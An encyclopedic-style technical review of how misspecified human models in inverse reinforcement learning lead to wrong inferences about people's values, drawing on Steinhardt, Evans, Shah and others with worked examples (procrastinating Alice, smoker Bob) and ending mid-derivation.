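# Model misspecification and latent variables in inverse reinforcement learning

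## Why a model can predict well and be wrong about what it cannot observe (2017)

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula. Driving is a standard example. A system watches an expert driver overtake, brake and yield, and infers how the driver weighs speed against comfort and the risk of a crash. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) recounts that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used IRL to learn driving styles in a highway simulation in 2004. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a planner in which a search procedure proposes safe paths and a scoring function learned by IRL picks the most human-like one. They tested it on more than 500 miles of real roads around Las Vegas. Some AI safety researchers hope to use the same kind of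 inference to learn what people value in general. In all these cases, the data do not contain the values being inferred.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the cars, and an *action* is what the driver does in it. The *transition function*, or dynamics, gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward function* scores states and actions, and represents what the driver wants. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 three steps away counts as γ³. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to find a good policy for a given reward function, whereas IRL tries to infer the reward function from behaviour.

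That requires a *human model*, an assumed rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. One of the most common, according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), is *Boltzmann rationality*:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the driver can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The sum runs over all available actions b, and β sets how reliably the driver picks the better action. If Q is 1 higher for overtaking than for waiting, a driver with β = 1 overtakes 73% of the time and a driver with β = 3 overtakes 95% of the time.

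Even with a correct human model, the data may not determine the reward function, because several reward functions can produce the same optimal policy, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. In a task without an end, for instance, adding a constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities above unchanged. A hidden quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data from a correct model would single it out, and in these cases the reward function is not. A wrong human model causes a different problem, and Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (early 2017) explains why it is worse than it looks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, republished the essay in his Value Learning sequence in November 2018. Shah aimed it at readers tempted to write a fixed list of human biases into an IRL system, though he thought even an inaccurate list would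 be better than assuming that people act optimally.

### Fitting a line to a curve

Steinhardt began with plain regression. A model is a family of probability distributions p(y | x; θ), one for each value of the parameter θ, and fitting the model means choosing a θ. The model is *well-specified* if some value θ₀ matches the process that produced the data, and *misspecified* if no value does. Misspecification is the normal case. A statistician's notebook, *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), says there are "very few situations" in which anyone should believe a model is well-specified, and lists how to interpret the parameters of misspecified models among the things its author still wants to understand.

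The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the θ that gives the observed data the highest probability. With a lot of data, this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between the true distribution and the model's that is zero only when the two coincide. In a well-specified family, the divergence is zero at θ₀, so the fit converges to θ₀, provided that no other parameter gives the same distribution and some technical conditions hold. In a misspecified family, no θ brings the divergence to zero, and the fit converges to the θ with the smallest average divergence over the inputs in the data.

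Steinhardt illustrated the problem with a straight line fitted to a quadratic. If y = x² with no noise and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest squared error is x − 1/6. It is never off by more than 1/6 there and accounts for 94% of the variation in y. On inputs spread evenly between 2 and 3, the best line is 5x − 37/6, which accounts for more than 99%. The fitted slope is therefore 1 or 5 depending on the range of inputs, and neither value is a property of the whole curve. At x = 3 the first line predicts 2.83 when the true value is 9, and more data from between 0 and 1 would not correct this error.

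Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that in linear regression, the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relationship is nonlinear. Two studies can therefore measure the same variables, fit the same model and report different coefficients even if neither made a mistake. They add that almost any curve looks straight over a narrow range of inputs, so a wrong linear model appears better when the data cover a narrower range.

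Misspecification differs from overfitting, in which a model has too much freedom for the amount of data and fits noise. Unlike overfitting, misspecification error persists even with unlimited data, because the best parameter differs between settings. Steinhardt blurred this distinction a little when he cited the correlation between margarine consumption and divorce rates as a good predictor that reveals no cause. A commenter objected that this correlation is a coincidence, which makes it look like ordinary overfitting. The commenter seems right, so the quadratic is a clearer example of misspecification.

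### A hidden variable between input and output

Someone who wants to know a driver's values cares less about θ than about a *latent variable*, a quantity in the model that is never observed and must be inferred. Steinhardt took the set-up from economics, where it is called a structural equation model. An input x influences a hidden z, and z influences an output y. In a model of shopping, x is what the analyst knows about the shopper and the goods, z is the shopper's utility function (how much each good is worth to them), and y is the purchase. In IRL, z is the reward function and y is the action.

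The natural procedure has two steps:

1. Find the θ that best predicts y from x. Since nobody observes z, the model's prediction sums over every value z might take: p(y | x; θ) = Σ_z p(y, z | x; θ).
2. Keep that θ and read off the hidden variable, using p(z | x, y; θ) where y is known and p(z | x; θ) where it is not.

Steinhardt wrote that the procedure ends up with the correct distribution over z if the model is well-specified. He then described a case where it does not, in which people want cold drinks on warm days but the data don't record the temperature.

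Suppose that a cold drink is worth 2 more to every shopper than a hot one on hot days and 2 less on cool days, and that half of all purchases fall on hot days. If shoppers choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, they buy the cold drink 88% of the time on hot days and 12% on cool days, or 50% overall. An analyst who cannot observe the temperature can go wrong in three ways.

- **The utilities move together.** A model with one fixed utility gap between the drinks fits best with a gap of zero. On this account shoppers are indifferent, when in fact they care a good deal every day.
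- **The uncertainty about utility grows.** A model that lets the gap vary from purchase to purchase can put it at +2 half the time and −2 the other half, at random. The sizes are right, but shoppers now have fickle tastes instead of a steady response to the weather.
- **Something else takes the credit.** Suppose half of the purchases come from a park kiosk, and 80% of the kiosk's sales fall on hot days. Cold drinks then make up 73% of kiosk sales, and the fitted model assigns kiosk customers a built-in preference for cold drinks of about 1.

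Steinhardt expected a mixture of all three in practice. The first two models predict single purchases equally well, at 50% each, but describe quite different people. The third causes some harm when someone acts on it. If the owner opens the kiosk in winter, the model predicts that 73% of sales will be cold drinks, but the true figure is 12%. Steinhardt's more serious example was the design of timber auctions, where an official has to know what bidders want to predict how they would bid under untried rules.

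Calling z the utility function does not make its inferred values roughly right. Steinhardt called the argument that it does a "notational sleight of hand". The likelihood in the first step depends on z only through the sum, so the fit chooses whatever values of z best predict the purchases, regardless of what z is called. The shopper's preferences may not even have the form of a utility function. But unlike the slope of a straight line fitted to x², which has no true value, the preferences of a shopper or a driver may well exist, so the inferred ones can be false.

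### Judging a hidden variable by many settings

As a remedy, Steinhardt proposes judging a value of θ or z by how well it predicts across many counterfactual settings (situations that could have arisen), rather than only in the one that supplied the data. Any feature of a utility function that would change somebody's behaviour in at least one of those settings must then match reality. The analyst can also trust predictions about an intervention, as long as it leads to one of the settings considered.

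The test detects misspecification in the examples above. The kiosk model fails it in winter. The line x − 1/6 fails it between x = 2 and x = 3, and the best single line for both ranges together, 3x − 7/6, is off by 1.17 at x = 0 and again at x = 3. For the lines, though, the test only shows that no line is adequate, without identifying a better family of functions.

Training a model to pass is harder still, and Steinhardt admitted that it was unclear how to do it, since nobody observes the counterfactual settings. Statisticians have a partial answer when the new setting is known in advance. They weight each data point by the ratio of its input's frequency in the new setting to its frequency in the old. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that with a misspecified model ordinary maximum likelihood is no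 longer the best choice and that this weighted version is optimal in certain cases. Their guarantee requires the weights to stay below some bound, so the old data must already cover the new setting. Weighting can't make up for missing data, such as at x = 3 when all the points lie between 0 and 1, or in cold weather when a kiosk has only opened in summer. Later researchers tried learning rewards from several environments at once. The remedy also has a limit in principle, since Steinhardt and Evans soon described an example, involving a smoker, in which it fails.

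A reader from Johns Hopkins University objected to the essay's remark that some people define causation as robust statistical correlation. Siblings' eye colours correlate reliably because siblings share parents, but neither colour causes the other. The example is correct but does little to undermine the essay, because Steinhardt had attributed the definition to others and had asked that the range of settings include the relevant intervention. Putting coloured contact lenses on one sibling is such an intervention, and it breaks the correlation. The objection does show that the remedy is only as good as the list of settings, and that somebody has to know enough about causes to draw up the list. The same reader doubted that counterfactuals get around misspecification at all, since predicting a counterfactual takes a model, which may itself be wrong. Steinhardt more or less concedes this in the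 admission about training.

A second commenter argued that misspecification is not the real problem, because a well-specified model with too little data can also predict well at first and then fail in new conditions. It can, but more data fixes that failure and does not fix misspecification. If we fit a quadratic, the correct family, to twenty points between 0 and 1 from y = x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its prediction at x = 3 has a standard error of about 1.9. With 20,000 points the standard error drops to about 0.06, while the straight line is still wrong by 6.17. Ge and colleagues proved more generally that a well-specified model's error in a new setting shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of data points, and that no other method improves on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The constant multiplying 1/n can be very large. For this quadratic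 it is 3 if the new inputs resemble the old ones and about 6,900 at x = 3.

Even with a perfectly specified model, unlimited data cannot determine which of the reward functions that differ by a constant is correct. The same commenter therefore went too far in suggesting that, when data are plentiful, inferences about hidden variables go wrong only in misspecified models.

The most interesting objection is that a capable learner would not keep using a bad model family. On this view, learning human values is a research project in anthropology. A system able to carry it out would notice that the data follow a curve, switch from a line to a quadratic, and keep replacing models until one appeared well-specified. This is plainly right for the line, because it runs below the curve at both ends and above it in the middle, and anyone who plots the errors will see the pattern. Ge and colleagues make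 the related suggestion that very large models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified.

But a family flexible enough to predict y may still get z wrong. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data had an R² (the share of variation accounted for) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to output gravitational force, the hidden quantity here, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and one contained only the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

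In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of this failure to the earlier team's division of the coordinates into bins. They fixed this and then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear read-outs of the network's internal activity recovered the shape of the orbital ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The network with 100 positions predicted better, so choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have favoured the one that encoded force less precisely.

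The commenter had in mind a scientist-like system that would compare explicit theories and could, in the drinks case, look up the weather. These networks are not such a system, so the experiments do not refute the objection. They do count against the idea that a model that predicts observables accurately will also learn the right hidden variables. Liu and colleagues also relied on prior knowledge to get Newtonian forces out of their network. They knew that two successive positions suffice in Newton's mechanics and which quantity to look for, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of human values.

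### When two models must share a hidden variable

Under some conditions, agreement in prediction does force agreement about what is hidden. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both assign the same probabilities to two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain them with different latent variables. Two conditions matter:

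- *Mediation*: once the latent variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is called *natural*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, at least approximately, because it can be determined from any sizeable portion of the gas, and two well-separated portions share no other information.

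The theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, exactly when hers is natural. If her latent is natural, it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂, so it is part of the information they share. All of that information has to pass through Bob's latent, which therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of Bob's whatever Bob's may be. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation trivially, so X₁ must determine Alice's latent. The same argument with X₂ completes the redundancy condition. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin of unknown bias is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The majority result of one batch is uncertain by 0.058 bits on average given the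 other batch, and the theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

The conditions are hard to meet for something like a driver's values. Let X₁ be the week's commuting and X₂ the weekend's trips. A taste for speed probably shows in both, but how much risk the driver would accept to avoid hitting a dog may show in neither, in which case redundancy fails. If unrecorded rain slows the driver on all seven days, mediation fails too, for the same reason that the missing thermometer caused problems in the drinks data.

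The theorem also assumes that the two agents already agree in their predictions, which is in doubt when a model is misspecified. A wrong model of a driver may predict almost correctly on the roads in the training data, as the line x − 1/6 stays close to x² between 0 and 1. The theorem gives no guarantee outside that range, for example at x = 3, where the line and x² are far apart.

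## How a wrong model of a person leads to wrong conclusions about their values (2017–2018)

Steinhardt's first essay was about models in general. In February 2017, Steinhardt and Owain Evans applied its argument to IRL in a second essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already warned in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) that a model could accurately predict the behavior of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and still be wrong about that person's values. Steinhardt and Evans thought IRL was a promising way for AI systems to learn human values, and wanted researchers to see the pitfalls early.

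In its Bayesian form, IRL starts from a prior P(R), the probability of each reward function R before any data. After the learner observes states s₀ to sₙ and actions a₀ to aₙ, the probability becomes

P(R | s₀…sₙ, a₀…aₙ) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ π_R(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here π_R is the policy that a person with reward function R would follow, and ∏ multiplies the probabilities that π_R gives to the observed actions. The transition function also affects which states occur, but its effect is the same for every R, so it cancels out. The human model supplies π_R, usually as the optimal policy plus random noise. The data affect the inferred R only through π_R, so a mistake in π_R carries over to the inferred values. Steinhardt and Evans discussed mistakes about the actions open to a person, what the person knows, and the person's long-term plans.

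### What the person could have done

If a learner assumes people had an option they did not have, it will take their failure to choose it as a sign of dislike. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices the cheaper, fuller pack nearby. The denominator of the Boltzmann rule sums over the available options. If she considered only the flashy pack, the probability of buying it is 1 whatever her tastes, so the purchase gives no information about them. If a robot instead models her as choosing between both packs, with β = 1, each purchase multiplies by 2.7 the odds that the flashy pack is worth 1 more to her rather than 1 less. Ten purchases multiply the odds by 22,000.

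Freedman and colleagues measured the damage from such errors in four simulated grids of 20 × 20 squares, some of which contained lava. A simulated person demonstrates the best route available to her. The robot knows what reaching the goal is worth to her, but has to infer how much she minds lava and each extra step. The researchers ran the inference once with her real set of routes and once with a wrong set, then compared the robot's behaviour. *Regret* is the reward lost by using the wrong set, measured by her true reward function. They excluded cases where she takes a route that the robot's model rules out, because the robot could notice those and fall back on a safe policy. They ran 24 simulations for each kind of error.

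| Routes the robot assumed, compared with her real ones | Did she have the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

As long as the person had the best route available, the robot's errors about her options did almost no harm on average. Assuming too few routes tended to make the robot overconfident and assuming too many made it underconfident, with exactly opposite effects on regret. Freedman and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the person would choose the same route from her actual set as from the set the robot assumes, and any pairing of the two sets is as likely as the reverse pairing. Swapping the sets flips the sign of the regret, so the expected regret is zero. Single runs still went wrong, however, and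 the effects don't cancel if a designer always errs in the same direction.

The severe case is when the robot's set leaves out some of her real routes and also includes a better one that she did not have. Regret then reached 24.7 in the worst run, compared with 1.6 when the robot's set only had too many routes. This happens because her choice can be the worst route in the robot's set. In one example, she has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative in the robot's set is shorter and has less lava, so the robot infers that she likes both lava and long walks. If the robot's set also contains the worse route she turned down, the robot at least infers correctly that she dislikes lava.

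Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large assumed set of options. This does not help with the peanut shopper. The robot's set contains everything in hers, but it still learns the opposite of the truth because she considered only one pack and so turned nothing down. The advice also does badly in their one test of a realistic bias. A person who takes "goal" to mean the end of the route considers only routes that finish there, while the robot assumes she also considered one that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The regret in this test was 0.67. The main experiment drew its sets at random, which Freedman and colleagues admit is unrealistic, and human blind spots may well lead to higher regret than random ones.

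Steinhardt and Evans also pointed out that IRL needs a list of states and actions before it can infer values, and a video or a history book does not come divided up that way. Suppose someone attacks a pilot in a film, and he hits back by reflex. People disagree about whether the blow is an action that reveals his values. Labelling it as one assumes that it does, and the IRL algorithm cannot correct the label because it never observes the mental processes that connect rewards to actions. Click logs avoid the labelling problem, but they cover only what people do at a computer.

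### What the person knew, and why Alice waits

Suppose someone walks to a cafe that has already closed. If the human model assumes that people have full knowledge, the learner rules out a drink as the reason for the trip and infers some other preference, such as a liking for walks. Someone else takes a drug widely known not to work. They may wrongly believe that it works, they may have picked up the wrong pill, or they may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. If the model ignores forgetting, the learner might infer that a person who keeps resetting a forgotten password enjoys resetting passwords.

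Evans and colleagues had studied a version of the cafe problem with a map of restaurants. A walker takes the long way round to a vegetarian cafe, past a closed noodle shop. She may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or she may have avoided the short route because it passes a donut shop and she did not trust herself to resist. The route is evidence that she likes noodles if she firmly believed the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. So the learner has to infer her beliefs and preferences together, because wrong assumptions about her beliefs will lead to errors about her preferences.

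The walker who distrusts herself has a bias called *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. A simple version divides the value of an outcome by 1 plus the delay in days. She would then prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is valued at $55. But she would prefer $110 in 31 days, valued at $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, valued at $3.23. On day 30 this preference reverses, because the choice is then between $100 now and $110 tomorrow.

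Steinhardt and Evans used this bias in their main example. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Suppose the work has a utility of −1 for her and brings a reward of 2.5 a day later. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits, expecting to work tomorrow. The next day the values are the same, and she waits again. On the ninth day she can no longer wait, and she works because 0.25 is better than the 0 she would get by giving up the reward.

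Finishing early is slightly better in the essay's set-up, so an optimal agent would do the task on the first day or not at all. A learner that assumes optimality therefore infers from the first day's waiting that the reward is below 1, when it is actually 2.5.

The essay's simulation used two models to infer the reward from Alice's nine choices, with the cost of work fixed at 1. The "Optimal" model treated her as an optimal planner with an unknown amount of random noise. The "Possibly Discounting" model also allowed her to be a hyperbolic discounter, with the strength of the bias unknown. After six days of waiting, the Optimal model implied that the reward was almost certainly worth less than the work, so an assistant relying on it would have had good grounds to remove the paper from her calendar. When she finally did the task, the model's average estimate jumped back to slightly above the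 prior mean because it now explained the whole sequence as noise, and the nine days of observation had provided almost no information about how much she cared. The Possibly Discounting model never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

The simulation shows how each model interprets a procrastinator, but Steinhardt and Evans made up Alice's choices, so it doesn't show whether real procrastinators are like her. Chebolu and Dayan argue that procrastination has several distinct forms, and they simulate three possible causes: exponential discounting, inconsistent discounting, and waiting for a more interesting task. If Alice's reward came on a fixed date, like a grade at the end of term, even a consistent, exponential discounter would leave the work until last, because postponed effort counts for less. The Possibly Discounting model can't represent someone who is waiting for a better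 task, so even with one bias added to the human model, it is misspecified for that person too.

Other work suggests that allowing for such biases is still better than ignoring them. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, adapted an IRL algorithm to people with two decision systems, so that interventions based on the inferred goals would help rather than hinder them. Evans and colleagues showed 50 volunteers a walker who chose donuts on two of three trips and seemed to be trying to avoid temptation on the other. Their model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the vegetarian cafe, while a model without the bias inferred that she preferred donuts. Of the volunteers, 54% judged that she preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak evidence that people allow for temptation as the model does,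 but it counts against the idea that they simply go by what someone chooses most often. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* examines the separate question of whether behaviour can identify a hyperbolic discounter's reward function.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Alice's task took one day of work, but many goals take months, and the usual data are poorly suited to inferring them. Internet companies hold short snapshots of very many people. When each snapshot samples a different group, economists call the data repeated cross-sections. They call a long record of the same people panel data. Steinhardt and Evans illustrated the difference with an election poll. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points between two samples, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% left. Pollsters could distinguish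 these cases only by following the same voters.

The same ambiguity arises when inferring values. If 100 people each do 99 days of dull work to reach a goal on day 100, a snapshot of each on a random day will show, on average, 99 doing dull work and one reaching a goal. The snapshots would look much the same if 99 of them simply enjoyed dull work. Some companies follow individuals for years, but only online, so their logs may show a student reading course notes most evenings but not the exam and the internship that the reading was for.

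Long plans also make the inference fragile, even with a complete record of one person. Suppose we observe one of those people for all 100 days. A model in which the person enjoys dull work predicts dull work every day and is right 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal can be right every day, but if a minor error makes it wrong on two days, it scores 98%, which is lower than the first model.

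The correct model can still score worse than the wrong one under a finer measure than the number of correct predictions. The *log score* averages the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the actions that occurred, so it ranks models by the geometric mean of those probabilities. Suppose the enjoyment model gives dull work 99% every day, and so gives the action on day 100 only 1%. Its geometric mean is 0.99^0.99 × 0.01^0.01, or about 94.6%. Suppose also that the correct model has the goal right but underestimates the person's diligence, and so gives each observed action 90%. Its geometric mean is 90%, so it has the lower score even though it predicts the right action on all 100 days. A Bayesian learner that began with even odds would end up favouring the enjoyment model by about 140 to 1.

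The mistake matters when circumstances change. If a short cut to the goal appears, the enjoyment model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the chores. Steinhardt and Evans suggested concentrating on the accuracy of the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, in this case the prediction for day 100. But identifying that day requires already having some information about the goal.

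Steinhardt and Evans also considered the objection that a model that knows about the exam should predict many small details better, since someone studying for an exam does not study like someone who reads textbooks for fun. Over 100 days, these details could easily outweigh one missed prediction. They called the objection reasonable and answered with a precedent from language modelling. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. Yet in 2017 the models that best predicted the next word treated text as a plain sequence, and models with trees built in did worse or were not used. According to the essay, this was because trees matter mainly in rare sentences with long or nested dependencies, which hardly affect the average score.

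### Did the language models learn grammar anyway?

In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate each sentence together with its grammar tree. They compared these with plain models, some of which received meaningless filler tokens so that they used a similar amount of computation. At 500 million parameters, the tree model had a perplexity (a form of the log score in which lower is better) of 13.86, against 14.02 for the plain model with one filler token per word. So trees no longer make prediction worse, at least at this size, but they improve it by only about 1%. The tree model did much better on BLiMP (83% against 71%), which tests whether a model finds a grammatical sentence more probable than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A large difference in grammatical competence thus barely changes the average score,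 much as the essay supposed. At a billion parameters, the best tree model had no clear advantage on ordinary tasks over a plain model with matched computation, though it still did better on grammar.

Plain models have still learned a good deal of syntax from predicting text. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies and found that models do well on formal matters such as agreement but less well where grammar interacts with meaning. On the BLiMP benchmark, the best model equalled or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the models scored at least 90% on 115 of 128 sentence templates drawn from many languages. In a sense, grammar trees also appear inside the networks. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes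 a method that finds directions in a model's internal activity along which the distance between two words matches their distance in the tree.

This supports the objection that Steinhardt and Evans were answering. If a network can pick up grammar that nobody built into it, a large enough predictor of human behaviour might pick up people's plans. It is less clear whether the network uses what a researcher can read out of it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that in three of four sets of test sentences, recovering the crucial grammatical link from a model's activity was not associated with the model choosing the right sentence. For *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026), researchers intervened on the components that link verbs to their subjects. This affected the model's preferred word only marginally more than intervening on random components did, though it affected the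 full range of next words significantly more. According to Graichen and colleagues, only 19% of studies intervene on a model. Linguists at least had syntax trees to compare their results with. Anyone searching a behaviour predictor for Alice's goals would first need some people whose goals were already known.

### Bob the smoker

In the examples so far, the wrong model eventually makes a wrong prediction, if only when the cafe is open or a short cut appears. Steinhardt's remedy of testing a model across many counterfactual settings would catch such errors, but not the one in the final example from Steinhardt and Evans. Bob has smoked for years and would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health risks, or he may think that he would relapse whatever he did. One theory is that he values smoking, and another is that he does not but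 is addicted. The first theory correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, including the one with the treatment. Steinhardt and Evans therefore wrote that even "an infinite series of random counterfactual scenarios" would not lead standard IRL to his true values.

Steinhardt and Evans call this a more profound kind of misspecification. A model in which Bob values cigarettes may match everything he does. The error is entirely in the hidden variable, his values, so observing his actions cannot reveal it. An assistant relying on this model would still do harm, for instance by offering him cigarettes at odd moments.

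The assistant would face the same problem if we said that Bob does prefer smoking and merely wishes he didn't, because that only changes what the word "values" covers. It would still have to decide whether to serve the preference or the wish, and it couldn't tell which from Bob's behaviour. People usually decide such cases from their experience of addiction and their sense of what others care about, and Steinhardt and Evans doubted that anyone could easily turn this knowledge into formal assumptions. They concluded that predicting actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning values.

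Steinhardt and Evans suggested that people who put more effort into a decision, by thinking for longer, consulting experts or trying out the options first, may choose more in keeping with their true values. If so, a learner could ignore most behaviour and predict only what someone would choose after enough reflection. This premise is plausible, but it is itself a model of humans and can be wrong. If Bob is in denial, for example, he might reflect for a month and still choose to smoke. Steinhardt and Evans considered it an open problem to turn the idea into a workable and safe algorithm.

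Shah's sequence is about whether an AI system could learn from human behaviour a utility function that is safe to maximise. To do better than people, the system has to allow for their mistakes, but it cannot infer both the mistakes and the values without further assumptions. One such assumption would be a fixed list of biases, a temptation Shah had in mind when he republished Steinhardt's essay. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, his recap of the argument, Shah wrote that people are too complicated for any such list to be right, and that misspecification is "particularly thorny for value learning". He included the essay Steinhardt wrote with Evans because it points out that the errors need not come from biases. He regarded some of its concerns as practical problems, since short snapshots of behaviour would be no obstacle to someone who knew a person's entire policy. He also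 left open the possibility that an incorrect model of human mistakes could still lead to a good outcome if it was not too wrong.

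## Attempts to correct or learn the model of the person (2018–2026)

An alternative to assuming a fixed list of biases, if no such list can be right, is to learn the human model from data along with the reward function. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone is not enough to do this, even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every state. They call the human model a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. Let π be the person's actual policy. One possible planner has p(R) = π for every R, so under that planner all reward functions fit the data equally well. Under such a planner, Alice the procrastinator would work on day nine whatever her reward function was, so her behaviour gives no evidence about what she wants.

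Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out such planners. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's policy, and the constant planner is hardly more complicated than that policy, whereas a realistic account of the person's biases is probably longer. A person who competently pursues R also behaves exactly like one who always picks the worst action for −R, and the two descriptions are about equally long. A machine that adopted the second description would work against everything the person wants. This argument about simplicity is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about the reward function or the planner, which observation cannot supply.

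### Learning the planner from demonstrations

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a person's biases can be learned under a few such assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out a planner that always picks the worst action, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks.

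Their planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the standard procedure for computing Q. Gradient descent can adjust the network to fit known rewards, or adjust the rewards to fit a trained network. The researchers simulated six demonstrators on 14 × 14 grids: an optimal one, two hyperbolic discounters (one of whom foresees temptation), a myopic one, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. They also simulated a version of each with Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve. The score is the true reward that an optimal agent earns by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum. The table shows the average score within each group.

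| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

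Learning the planner beat both standard assumptions on average, but the network only approximates good planning, which made it less accurate. For an optimal demonstrator, exact calculation scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this inaccuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning. Their conclusion holds for demonstrators without noise, where the exact method did best despite ignoring their biases, but not for noisy ones, where assuming near-optimality worked very badly and learning did much better. An exact method that allowed for noise might have beaten both, but the results do not include one.

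Their appendix reports a case in which testing a model in a changed setting, as Steinhardt had proposed, did not expose its fault. One variant skipped the step of first training the planner to be optimal. The researchers moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and used each variant to predict what the optimal demonstrator would do. The variant that skipped the step was right 72% of the time, and the next best 64%. Yet an agent that pursued its inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum. The planner and the rewards had adapted to each other, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest, so that together they predicted well although the inferred rewards were meaningless.

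### Choosing the assumption that fails less badly

When no human model is exactly right, a designer can still ask which wrong model does the least harm. Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two models in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. A *literal* person pursues her goal, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that show the robot what the goal is. For example, a robot may need to learn whether it is allowed to walk on the grass. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, and a pedagogic person always takes the grass. Suppose the robot sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal and starts from even odds, it becomes 67% confident that the grass is off limits. If it assumes she is pedagogic, it becomes certain. When the person is literal and the grass is allowed, a robot that assumes she is pedagogic will therefore become certain half the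 time that the grass is off limits, and be wrong.

Milli and Dragan proved that the asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share a payoff U. Write H₀ for the literal person and R₀ for the robot that responds best to her. H₁ is the pedagogic person, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the robot that responds best to H₁. Then

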